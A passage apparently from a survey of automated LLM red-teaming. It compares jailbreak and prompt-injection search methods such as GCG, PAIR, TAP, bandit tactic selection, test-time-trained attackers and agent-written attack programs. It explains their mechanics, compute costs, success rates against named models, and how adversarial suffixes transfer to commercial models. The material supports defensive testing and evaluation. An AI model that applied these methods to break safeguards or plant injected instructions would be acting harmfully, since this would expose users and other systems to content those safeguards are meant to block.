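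Generated goals also let the researchers train an attacker for prompt injection, which has no general test of failure. A reply that urges exercise is fine if the user asked for fitness advice, but not if the user asked for a summary of a web page where someone had planted an instruction to urge exercise. The researchers trained attackers to plant instructions in web pages, then tested them on new goals, with the instructions planted in the results of the model's calls to software functions. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

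### Learning which instructions to give

Another approach keeps the attacker's weights fixed and learns which instructions to give it. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) starts from public collections of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. An earlier method, WildTeaming, combines these at random and has an attacker LLM turn each combination into a prompt. Even with one tactic per request, there are 672 million combinations, so random choice may miss the ones that work well against a particular target.

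Zymet and colleagues choose the combinations with a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly picks among options with unknown rewards. For each attempt, the algorithm draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network estimates how likely each is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm then gives each combination a random score, drawn from a bell curve centered on the estimate and as wide as its uncertainty, and tries the combination with the highest score. The result is added to the network's training data.

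The random draw makes the program explore. Suppose combination A has an estimated reward of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and B has 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. B will still get the higher draw about a quarter of the time because its estimate is less certain. One setting controls the width of the curves. The table shows the effect over 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B.

| How the program chose combinations | Success rate | Different requests among the successes | Average similarity of successful prompts |
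|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.8% | 864 | 0.26 |
| Bandit, more exploration | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.27 |
| Bandit, less exploration | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.35 |

With more exploration, the bandit found more failures than random choice without making the prompts more alike. With less exploration, it found 4,500 successes, but these covered fewer requests and used each one about four times. A developer who wants to know how many kinds of failure exist might therefore prefer the more exploratory bandit, despite its much lower success rate.

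The researchers also report success rates of 100% on Mistral 7B and 93.4% on Llama 3 70B for HarmBench requests. It is hard to tell from these figures how much the bandit contributed, because the program could make 150 attempts per request. Even at the random method's 8.8% success rate, 150 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. Some requests are much harder than others, so the random method might do worse than this calculation suggests, but the test did not include it. The figures for competing methods came from another paper.

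### Training during a single attack

*Red-TTT* updates the attacker's weights during the attack, using the target's replies to a single request. It makes its 120 attempts in 15 rounds of eight. After each round, it scores the replies and adjusts a small set of extra weights attached to the attacker. It resets these weights before the next request.

The reward gives credit for partial compliance, so the attacker can learn something even from a round of eight failures. It combines StrongREJECT's grade with the HarmBench classifier's probability and adds a small bonus if the target engages with the request.

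The attack needs only one success, so the training also favours the best attempt over the average one. Ordinary methods compare each reward with the group's mean. *Red-TTT* gives attempt i out of n the weight

Aᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ) − 1/n

where rᵢ is its reward and β controls how strongly the training favours the top. A positive weight makes the attacker more likely to write that prompt again. The table compares the two methods for four toy attempts, with β = 1.

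| Reward | Difference from the mean | *Red-TTT*'s weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −0.22 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.16 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.01 |
| 3 | +1.5 | +0.39 |

*Red-TTT* reinforces only the best attempt, whereas ordinary training would reinforce the two best. The program raises β over the rounds, so the early updates are broader. It also includes the best earlier prompts in later updates so that the attacker doesn't lose them.

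Updating the weights raised the average success rate across the same attackers and target models from 56% to 72%. It also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests on which 120 independent attempts had all failed, depending on the attacker and the target. On Llama 3 8B, the simplest attacker would have needed about 17 times as many independent attempts to do as well.

The benefit depends on several settings. For that attacker on Llama 3 8B, the full method scored 66% and independent sampling scored 49%. Switching to the ordinary weights cut the full method's score to 50%, and leaving out the earlier prompts cut it to 46%. Using three rounds of 40 attempts instead of 15 rounds of 8 also gave 46%. Still, the standard settings scored higher than independent sampling in all 12 combinations of attacker and target.

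### Which training choices matter

In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) varied one part of a learned attack at a time. They trained a small neural network, rather than the attacker LLM, to choose which of five operations to apply to a prompt, such as shortening or rephrasing it. A helper LLM does the rewriting.

They compared two rewards based on how similar the target's reply is to a reference answer. The *dense* reward is the average similarity, so it can reflect small improvements. The *sparse* reward is 1 if the similarity exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The table shows success rates on four small open models.

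| Target model | Unmodified requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14% | 32% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16% | 63% | 46% |
| Tiny Aya | 39% | 59% | 49% |

The paper's summary attributes success mainly to dense rewards and long episodes (more rewriting steps before the program starts again), but these results only partly support that. The dense reward was slightly better on the two Llama models and clearly worse on the other two. It was better in every test where a separate safety classifier also screened the prompts and replies, probably because successes are rarer there and a sparse reward is nearly always zero. Long episodes helped on the Llama models, made no clear difference on Tiny Aya and did worse than five-step episodes on Qwen.

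Other changes did not help on any of the models. Doubling the number of operations to ten lowered success, probably because the network had more to learn from the same number of attempts. Training on all 520 available requests worked worse than training on 20, but five were too few. A bonus for reaching a similarity threshold gave no benefit, and a second learning algorithm performed about as well as the first.

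The success rates are hard to interpret. A reply counted as a success if it was similar enough to the reference answer and contained no refusal words, so the test reused the similarity measure that the reward was based on. Some reference answers may also have been refusals, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge could inflate the rates. They compared the trained network with unmodified requests, not with randomly chosen operations, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning.

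### Searching over attack procedures

In all these methods, people design the search procedure and the program searches for prompts. *Claudini* instead used AI agents to redesign gradient searches, and two other projects from 2026 apply the idea to attacks that need only the target's replies.

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write complete attack programs, which use a separate attacker LLM to write prompts. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several candidate programs based on an archive of earlier programs and their success rates. AgenticRed fully evaluates the candidate that does best on a small set of requests, then adds it to the archive. This is an evolutionary search in which each member of the population is a program that can attack any request.

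The archive began with two methods, the stronger of which succeeded on about 50% of HarmBench requests to Llama 2 7B. Within six generations, GPT-5 had written a program that reached 96%. A program for Llama 3 8B reached 98% within four generations.

Replies to these attacks averaged only 0.58 and 0.59 on StrongREJECT, which also grades how useful the replies are, so many of the successes may have been of limited use to an attacker. The comparison with older methods also needs care. Yuan and colleagues list PAIR at 75% on Llama 3 8B, whereas *Red-TTT* measured 11% to 15%. The two tests were set up differently, and the gap shows that knowing which method was used is not enough to judge how strong a test was.

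GPT-5 relied heavily on existing ideas. Its best program reinvented the genetic algorithm, combining halves of successful prompts and making random additions. In the Llama 2 run, all ten generations used genetic operations and prompt templates. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger starting method from the archive, progress stopped after the second generation. Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 also made the search much less effective.

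In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, edits a single program file that controls how the attack writes prompts, combines techniques and chooses targets. After each edit, the program runs for five minutes, and three LLM judges from different companies assess the replies by majority vote. The agent also sees which techniques worked on which models, along with sample replies and the judges' reasons. The system keeps the edit if the overall score has risen since the previous cycle and otherwise restores the earlier version. The success rate makes up 60% of the score, with 10% each for prompt variety, prompt novelty, coverage of harm categories and coverage of target models.

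Gautam and colleagues tested whether editing the whole program was useful by restricting what the agent could change in two other runs. All three runs lasted 30 cycles and targeted GPT-4.1.

| What the agent could change | Average success rate, cycles 18–30 | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and prompt templates | 64% | 83% |
| The whole program | 79% | 85% |

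The best cycles of the last two versions are almost equal, so full access helped mainly by keeping the success rate high. When the agent could only add templates, each new template made the prompts novel for a cycle or two before they became repetitive again. The comparison covers one target and appears to include only one run of each version, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

Newer models were much harder to attack. In a separate run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the initial techniques levelled off at a 1–2% success rate, and the agent had to restructure the program to make progress. Gautam and colleagues collected 200 successful prompts from this run. When they retested them all, 12% worked on GPT-5.4 and 27% on o4-mini.

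### How strong the attacker needs to be

An attacker LLM may fail because it isn't capable enough to write a prompt that would work. The difference in ability between attacker and target, called the *capability gap*, matters most when the target is one of the strongest models available, because a tester may have no attacker as capable.

However, a more capable model is not always a better attacker. Against Vicuna 13B, Chao and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 88% of the time with Mixtral as the attacker and 78% with Vicuna itself, but only 69% with GPT-3.5, which they list as the largest of the three. They suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker. They also found it easier to get the open models to follow the output format the program needed.

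The target's safety training matters too. In the *Red-TTT* tests, independent attempts by attackers based on a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini, 64% on Llama 3 8B, 47% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 43% on gpt-oss-20b. General ability alone doesn't explain these results, because the small gpt-oss-20b was slightly harder to attack than the much more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

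Training can also make up for an attacker's lack of general ability, as Beutel and colleagues' results on GPT-4 Turbo show. A low success rate with an untrained attacker is therefore weak evidence that a stronger target is safe. A useful check is to repeat the search with an attacker that is more capable or trained for the task. If the success rate rises sharply, the first result was mostly due to the attacker's limits.

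### Signs of a failing search

If the attacker LLM refuses to write attacks, the target can look more robust than it is. Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safety guardrails for this reason, and Gautam and colleagues' initial program discarded outputs that began with a refusal. A test report should state how many of the attacker's outputs were refusals or otherwise unusable, since 90 planned attempts may produce far fewer usable attacks.

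The attacker can also drift from its assigned goal to an easier one. Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak tests used a general moderation classifier to measure success. The two attackers trained to make several attempts at each goal succeeded 86% and 79% of the time by this measure, but when the researchers checked whether the replies met the specific goals, the rate was 3%. The attackers' reward averaged the two measures, and they learned to satisfy the classifier and largely ignore the goals. The prompt-injection attackers did not have this problem because the goal's own test was their only measure of success. *Red-TTT* guards against drift by reducing the credit for partial compliance when a prompt strays from the request.

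An attacker LLM can waste attempts by repeating itself even without any training. When Chao and colleagues let a PAIR stream run beyond 50 attempts, performance fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. Diversity scores don't always reveal repetition. Beutel and colleagues penalised an attacker for repeating earlier batches, and it scored higher on diversity than one rewarded only for success, but its prompts still looked fairly uniform to a human reader. They also had to penalise length because an attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text. Reading a sample of the successful prompts is therefore a better check than the score.

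Some attacks that a search's own judge marks as successful actually failed. Gautam and colleagues first gave their judges StrongREJECT's instructions. On human-labelled replies, only 67% of the successes these judges reported were real, because they often counted discussing a harmful topic as helping with it. New instructions raised this to 91%. Yuan and colleagues had five people assess 200 replies to their attacks and found that 91% of the judge's successes were real, but the judge also passed a quarter of the replies that people considered failures.

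A real success may also be hard to repeat, because models choose their words partly at random. When Gautam and colleagues sent successful prompts again, only about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. A search that stops at the first success tends to find prompts that worked by chance, so the tester should send each successful prompt several more times and report how often it works.

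## Comparing methods by cost and success

Most searches find more failures the longer they run, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the resources used. Researchers often call a method "query efficient", but they use the phrase for savings in several different resources.

### What to count

A search can query the target model for a reply or for the loss of a candidate input, which the model computes without writing anything. The second kind of query is called a *candidate evaluation*. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that a standard GCG run makes 256,000 candidate evaluations and then generates a single reply. PAIR needs a reply to every prompt, up to 90 per request. If PAIR uses all 90, GCG makes about 2,800 times as many queries as PAIR when both kinds count equally, but PAIR makes 90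 times as many as GCG when only replies count.

Even a single paper can count queries in two ways. Chao and colleagues describe PAIR, which often needs fewer than twenty queries, as more than 250 times as efficient as methods such as GCG. That factor is consistent with the 5,120 queries listed for GCG in an appendix table. Their main table lists 256,000, which would make the factor 12,800 at twenty queries for PAIR.

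The average query counts also cover only successful searches. PAIR's successes against GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average, but it failed on 52% of requests after using all 90 allowed queries. Counting those failures, it used about 121 queries per success. Against Llama 2, where PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests, counting the failures raises the average from 56 queries per success to about 2,200.

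A developer who has the weights can query the model without risking suspension, so the limit is the time and money that computation takes. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair ASR* that commercial providers limit the rate of requests and may warn or block users who keep sending attacks. For outsiders using these services, the scarce resource is therefore replies from the target, since they can run an attacker LLM elsewhere as often as their budget allows. They usually can't work out the target's FLOPs either, because companies rarely publish the size of their models.

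### From queries to FLOPs

FLOPs put the different kinds of work on one scale. If a model has N parameters (another name for its weights) and processes L tokens, the usual estimates are

forward pass ≈ 2 × N × L

backward pass ≈ 4 × N × L

Suppose the target has 7 billion parameters and each GCG candidate is 100 tokens long, including the request. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured average lengths of 80 to 120. The cost of GCG is then:

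- one candidate evaluation: 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs
- one step, with 512 evaluations and a forward and backward pass for the gradient: 515 × 1.4 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs
- 500 steps: 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

For PAIR, suppose that the attacker LLM and the judge also have 7 billion parameters. In each round, the target reads and writes 250 tokens. The attacker processes 1,500, because its instructions and history are long, and the judge processes 2,000. The cost is:

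- one round: 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 3,750 = 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs
- 90 rounds: 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs

The gap shrinks from a factor of 2,800 to a factor of 76. The target does only 7% of the computation in a PAIR round, so counting target queries leaves out the other 93%. With a 70-billion-parameter attacker, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 17. Storing results for the unchanged part of an input would lower both totals.

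Chao and colleagues tested PAIR and GCG on 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Against Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on 10% of the requests and GCG on 54%. If every search used its full standard budget, each GCG success would cost about 14 times as much as each PAIR success. On JailbreakBench requests to Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% and GCG on 56%, so each GCG success would cost about 120 times as much.

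| What is counted, per request | GCG | PAIR | GCG relative to PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies from the target | 1 | up to 90 | 1/90 |
| All queries to the target | 256,000 | up to 90 | 2,800 times |
| FLOPs in the example above | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | up to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 76 times |
| Elapsed time on Vicuna | 1.8 hours | 34 seconds | 190 times |
| Money, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour for GCG | $3.60 | $0.026 | 140 times |

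The times and PAIR's price come from Chao and colleagues. The time comparison somewhat favors PAIR because it uses PAIR's average time to a success on an easy target but GCG's time for a full run. Chao and colleagues also list 366 MB of memory for PAIR and 72 GB for GCG, but PAIR's figure excludes the servers that ran the language models.

A tester can also divide the same number of FLOPs differently between improving the prompt and sampling replies. GCG samples one reply, which takes less than 0.01% of its computation. Beyer and colleagues moved some of the budget to sampling in five attacks, including GCG, BEAST and PAIR, and this raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. A comparison that runs each method on its original schedule may therefore understate some methods' success rates.

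### Same requests and judge, different budgets

Early comparisons standardised the test but not the amount of search each method could do. In 2024, HarmBench compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, using the same requests and the same way of judging replies. This removed two large sources of disagreement between papers, but each method kept its own search settings and stopping rules.

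*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on how strange the input can be. Under its *threat model*, or statement of what an attacker is allowed to do, the attacker may send one message to a model with a safety-minded system prompt. The message must pass a perplexity filter based on *bigrams*, or pairs of neighbouring tokens.

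The researchers built the filter by counting bigrams in about a trillion tokens of text. If "dark" occurs 1,000 times and "purple" follows it 20 times, the filter gives "purple" after "dark" a probability of about 0.02. Adding one to every count keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. The filter then computes the perplexity of each run of eight tokens from its seven bigrams. It rejects a message if the result reaches 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. Unlike perplexity computed by the target model, this score is the same for every target and requires only table lookups.

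One study ran five attacks on ten models with 300 HarmBench requests, first without a filter and then with each attack redesigned to pass one. One of the five, random search, is Andriushchenko and colleagues' method, which starts from a handwritten prompt.

| Attack | Mean of ten models, no filter | Mean, adapted to the filter | Llama 2 7B, no filter | Llama 3.1 8B, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
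| Random search | 89% | 82% | 82% | 97% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% | 1% | 2% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 4% | 4% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

The filter stopped nearly all the original GCG and random-search inputs, but the adapted versions of both methods still beat the three methods designed to write fluent text. Random search also used the fewest FLOPs, so its lead does not come from using more compute. The order of the other methods is less certain because each had its own stopping rule.

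The choice of attack also changes which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B resisted GCG much better than Llama 2 7B did, but random search broke Llama 3.1 8B more often than Llama 2 7B. A tester who ran only GCG would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for random search, the stronger attack.

A defense that takes more compute to break can also be mistaken for a more robust one. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, random search adapted to the bigram filter succeeded 62% of the time, using a median of 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. When Boreiko and colleagues measured perplexity with Llama 2 itself, the adapted search also succeeded 62% of the time but used a median of 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A limit of 10¹⁷ FLOPs would have cut off at least half of the searches against the second filter and made it look much stronger than the first.

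Comparing dozens of methods takes a lot of programming. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave this work to AI agents. One agent turned an attack's paper into a specification, another wrote the program, and a third checked the program against the specification. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. The agents reproduced 30 attacks, eight of them using only the text of the attack's paper. When the researchers matched each paper's settings, the new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

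That average makes the match look closer than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, with an average size of 5.7. Another agent tried to repair programs that fell more than 10 points short, but not programs that scored too high. Still, most of the published figures held up under the same settings.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the only judge. But they kept each attack's default settings, so methods that make more attempts by default had an advantage.

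### Equal budgets

Rankings change when researchers equalise the budget. *Claudini* gave all 33 earlier methods the same number of FLOPs in its random-target test, and some published improvements on GCG disappeared. GCG's mean loss was 4.4, while MAGIC's was 5.2 and Faster-GCG's was about 10.8. Two other GCG variants kept their advantage: Jia and colleagues' method, which merges several swaps, reached 3.9, and TAO-Attack reached 3.3. BEAST, at 13.6, did slightly worse than random search.

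This ranking may not hold for jailbreaks, though. Random search did much worse than GCG here, where it had no handwritten prompt, but much better than GCG in Boreiko and colleagues' test.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured compute on actual jailbreaks, counting the FLOPs used by the target, the attacker and the judge. They compared GCG, PAIR and a simple attack that applies a randomly chosen handwritten template at each step. They limited each search to ten steps per request and repeated the tests with ten random seeds. The table shows the success rate on HarmBench, followed by the average number of teraFLOPs (10¹² FLOPs) used per request by the point where half of the requests had succeeded.

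| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99%, 20 | 99%, 16 | 99%, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73%, 400 | 97%, 39 | 94%, 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36%, never | 98%, 31 | 86%, 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67%, 189 | 75%, 45 | 83%, 25 |

Templates needed the least compute to reach a 50% success rate on all four models, even where PAIR eventually succeeded more often. GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the larger Qwen 2.5 model as on the smallest one, while the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much. The extra safety training made Qwen3 harder to break with PAIR but easier with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks written in natural language.

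The results are an unfair measure of what GCG can eventually find, because it ran for only ten steps of 128 candidates. That is 1,280 evaluations, one two-hundredth of a standard run. The absolute compute figures also look too low. By the paper's formula and stated lengths, the judge alone should use about 30 teraFLOPs to assess one reply, but the table lists a total of 8 teraFLOPs for templates on the smallest model. Small differences between these figures therefore deserve little weight.

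He and colleagues compared 11 attack methods that need only the target's replies, using the number of replies as the common budget. They ran the methods on 200 HarmBench requests to five models, with up to 100 replies per request. The attacker LLM was always Qwen 2.5 7B, and Llama Guard 4 judged the results.

On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP was clearly ahead of Best-of-N after five replies, with success rates of 60.5% and 43.5%. After 100 replies, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, a difference of only nine requests. The table shows success within 100 replies for some of the methods.

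| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Mean of five models | Mean replies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack (eight handwritten templates) | 95.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | at most 8 |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 80.4 |

ReNeLLM looks extremely efficient because the table doesn't count its calls to the attacker LLM. It has the attacker rewrite each request, checks whether the rewritten version still seems harmful, and may ask for several more versions before it sends anything to the target. PAIR used more replies from the target than ReNeLLM but far fewer calls to the attacker. No method that used an attacker LLM had both the fewest target replies and the fewest attacker calls at every success rate. ReNeLLM might suit an outsider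 with strict limits on target queries better than a developer who pays for all the computation.

The ranking changed again on newer models. With a limit of 20 replies and a stricter judge, ReNeLLM succeeded on 31% of JailbreakBench requests to GPT-5 and TAP on 50%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, ReNeLLM succeeded on 54% and TAP on 12%. Best-of-N, which had done well on Llama 3.1, reached only 7% on GPT-5 and 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. He et al. then combined the cheap techniques that had worked best into a new method, which reached 85% on GPT-5, 80% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A low success rate for any one standard method was therefore poor evidence that these models were safe.

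Even with equal budgets, a method can be at a disadvantage if its settings don't suit the budget. Chao and colleagues designed PAIR for many short conversations, but He and colleagues appear to have run it as one conversation of up to 100 prompts, so their figures may understate what PAIR could do with 100 replies. The figures for Best-of-N may be too high, because it makes many attempts and the judge could wrongly count any of them as a success.

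### Why GCG scored both 56% and 2%

Zou and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 56% of individual requests to Llama 2 7B, while Chao and colleagues report 2% for the same attack and model in their main comparison.

| | Zou and colleagues | Chao and colleagues, main test | Chao and colleagues, appendix | Boreiko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 56% | 2% | 54% | 36% |
| Requests | First 100 in AdvBench | 100 from JailbreakBench | 50 from AdvBench | 300 from HarmBench |
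| System prompt | Default chat template | Llama 2's safety prompt | Not stated | Llama 2's safety prompt |
| Judge | Any reasonable attempt to comply, partly by human judgement | Llama Guard | Not stated | HarmBench classifier |

Search size does not explain the gap. Chao and colleagues used the original GCG code and, in the main test, the same 500 steps of 512 candidates. The 54% in their appendix also makes it unlikely that they failed to get GCG to work.

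The judge's errors explain less than half of GCG's drop from 56% to 2%. In Chao and colleagues' check of judges, Llama Guard missed 47% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies. If GCG's true success rate were 56%, a judge with those error rates would report about 33% (0.53 × 56% + 0.07 × 44%).

The same calculation comes much closer to the measured result for Vicuna. GCG scored 98% on Vicuna in the appendix and 56% in the main test, and switching from an accurate judge to Llama Guard would be expected to lower the score to 52%. The change of judge could therefore explain almost the whole drop on Vicuna, but something else must have made Llama 2 harder to break.

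The system prompt may not fully explain the difference in success rates. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model not to produce harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna's only asks for helpful, detailed and polite answers. But Boreiko and colleagues used Llama 2's safety prompt too, and GCG still succeeded 36% of the time.

The choice of test requests may also affect success rates. Chao and colleagues note that AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so one weakness can count as several successes, whereas JailbreakBench spreads its 100 requests evenly over ten categories. Yet plain GCG scored 65.5% on Llama 2 in the Faster-GCG tests, which also drew on JailbreakBench. Those tests used more generous scoring, which would raise the figure, but probably not from 2% to 65.5%.

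Stopping rules affect the comparison between methods more than they affect GCG's own result. If the judge misses a success, PAIR keeps searching and usually gets another chance, whereas GCG submits only the reply to its finished suffix for judging. So a judge that misses many jailbreaks makes PAIR use more queries but reduces the number of successes recorded for GCG. This may be why PAIR's score on Vicuna fell only from 100% to 88% between the appendix and the main test, though the attacker LLM also changed.

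GCG's score was probably lowered by a combination of a judge that missed many successes, a protective system prompt and a different set of requests. The published details don't show how much each contributed. Finding out would require rerunning GCG with and without the system prompt on both sets of requests, and having both judges mark the same replies.

Other papers have the same problem. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates from 23.7% to 88% for GCG on AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B. The 88% is not comparable with the rest because it measures a single suffix on the 25 requests used to find it, but the next highest is still 68%. The paper suggests that randomness in the search is a likely cause of the spread. With 100 requests, however, random variation in which requests succeed would usually move a rate near 50% by no more than about 10 points, so differences in set-up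 probably matter more. A reader can't compare two success rates without knowing the requests, system prompt, budget, stopping rule and judge used for each.

### Choosing a search

The simpler methods need much less compute than a full gradient search, so a developer can run them on every request first and use the gradient search only on requests where they fail. The table lists suggested starting points for common situations. A tester who needs strong evidence should run at least two methods of different kinds, because models in the comparisons above often resisted one attack but failed under another.

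| Access | Budget | Purpose | Search to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | About 10¹⁷ FLOPs or more per request | Find any input that breaks the model, readable or not | A tuned descendant of GCG, restarted several times | The loss falls but the model doesn't comply |
| Weights and gradients | About 10¹⁵ FLOPs per request | Compare many versions of a model quickly | Handwritten templates, then PAIR or TAP | Misses failures that only strange strings cause |
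| Token probabilities | Thousands of queries per request | Find failures without gradients | Random search from a handwritten prompt | A low score may reflect an outdated starting prompt |
| Replies only | About 10 queries per request | Make a quick check from outside | Handwritten templates, then TAP | The developer may have trained the model on well-known templates |
| Replies only | About 100 queries per request | Find a failure on as many requests as possible | Best-of-N and an attacker LLM, run separately | False alarms from the judge add up |
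| Replies only | Thousands of queries in total | Find many different kinds of failure | Quality-diversity search, or a bandit set to explore | Finds variety only in the features the tester chose |
| Replies only | Enough queries to train an attacker | Test the same model repeatedly | An attacker LLM trained with a reward for diversity | The attacker learns to satisfy the judge instead of the goal |

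## Testing whether findings transfer to other models

A tester often searches on one model to learn about another. An outsider who can't compute gradients for a commercial model can run GCG on an open model and try the results on the commercial one. A developer may want to know whether inputs that caused failures in last year's model still do so in its replacement. An input *transfers* if it also causes a failure in a model that wasn't used in the search.

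Researchers also use "transfer" to describe a suffix working on new requests or a search method working on new models. Suppose a search on toy model A finds a suffix that makes it answer "purple" to "What colour is a plum?" Sending the same question and suffix to model B tests whether that one input transfers. Attaching the suffix to "What colour is lavender?" tests whether it is *universal*, meaning it works across many requests. A suffix could be universal on A and still fail on B. The tester could also run the same algorithm from scratch on B, as *Claudini* did with its algorithms, or reuse an attacker LLM that was trained to attack A. Success in either case would show that the method transfers, even if no single input does.

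*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GCG and TAP in AgentDojo, a simulation in which an AI agent handles email, banking, travel and workplace chat while a program checks whether it carries out a planted instruction. Injections optimised over several tasks also worked on unseen tasks, but those optimised against two small open models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, did not transfer to GPT-5. When TAP searched against GPT-5 directly, it succeeded about 5% of the time.

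### Searching on several requests and models at once

To find a suffix that works widely, a program can minimise the sum of the losses over several requests and models:

L(s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Lᵢ(xⱼ, s)

Here Lᵢ(xⱼ, s) is the target-string loss of model i on request xⱼ with suffix s. Each request has its own target string. The table shows invented losses for two suffixes.

| Suffix | Model A, plum | Model A, lavender | Model B, plum | Model B, lavender | Sum |
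|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

A search that used only the plum question and model A would choose P, while the sum favours Q.

Zou and colleagues got better results by adding the requests one at a time, probably because few single-token swaps help with 25 requests at once when the suffix doesn't yet work on any of them.

GCG can add up gradients from different models only if the models share a tokenizer, because each entry in the gradient stands for one token in the vocabulary. A search that uses only losses, such as RAILS (*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, 2026), avoids this restriction because each model can tokenize the text in its own way. When RAILS searched on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together, the inputs it found succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 51.2% of requests to Gemini Pro. Adding source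 models with other tokenizers, such as Llama 3, raised success on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%.

### The 2023 GCG experiment

Zou and colleagues ran the best-known transfer test. They ran three searches, each using GCG for 500 steps on 25 harmful requests, and kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each. Two of the searches used Vicuna 7B and 13B and differed only in their random seeds. The third also included Guanaco 7B and 13B, two other open chatbots. The researchers then tried the three suffixes on five commercial models, using 388 new requests.

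| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
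| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the *ensemble* row, a request is a success if any of four inputs worked: the request with any one of the three suffixes, or with all three joined together. An ensemble scores at least as high as its best input, and much higher if the inputs succeed on different requests. On GPT-4, three inputs with success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% would reach a combined 65% if they succeeded independently. The ensemble reached only 46.9%, even with one more input, so the inputs tended to work on the same requests.

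The columns are not fully comparable. PaLM-2 gave eight replies to each input, while the GPT and Claude models gave one. A single failure among the eight was enough to count, so PaLM-2's 66.0% allows up to 32 replies per request. Claude 2's 2.1% amounts to eight requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had stopped some requests before they reached the model, which may partly explain the low rate.

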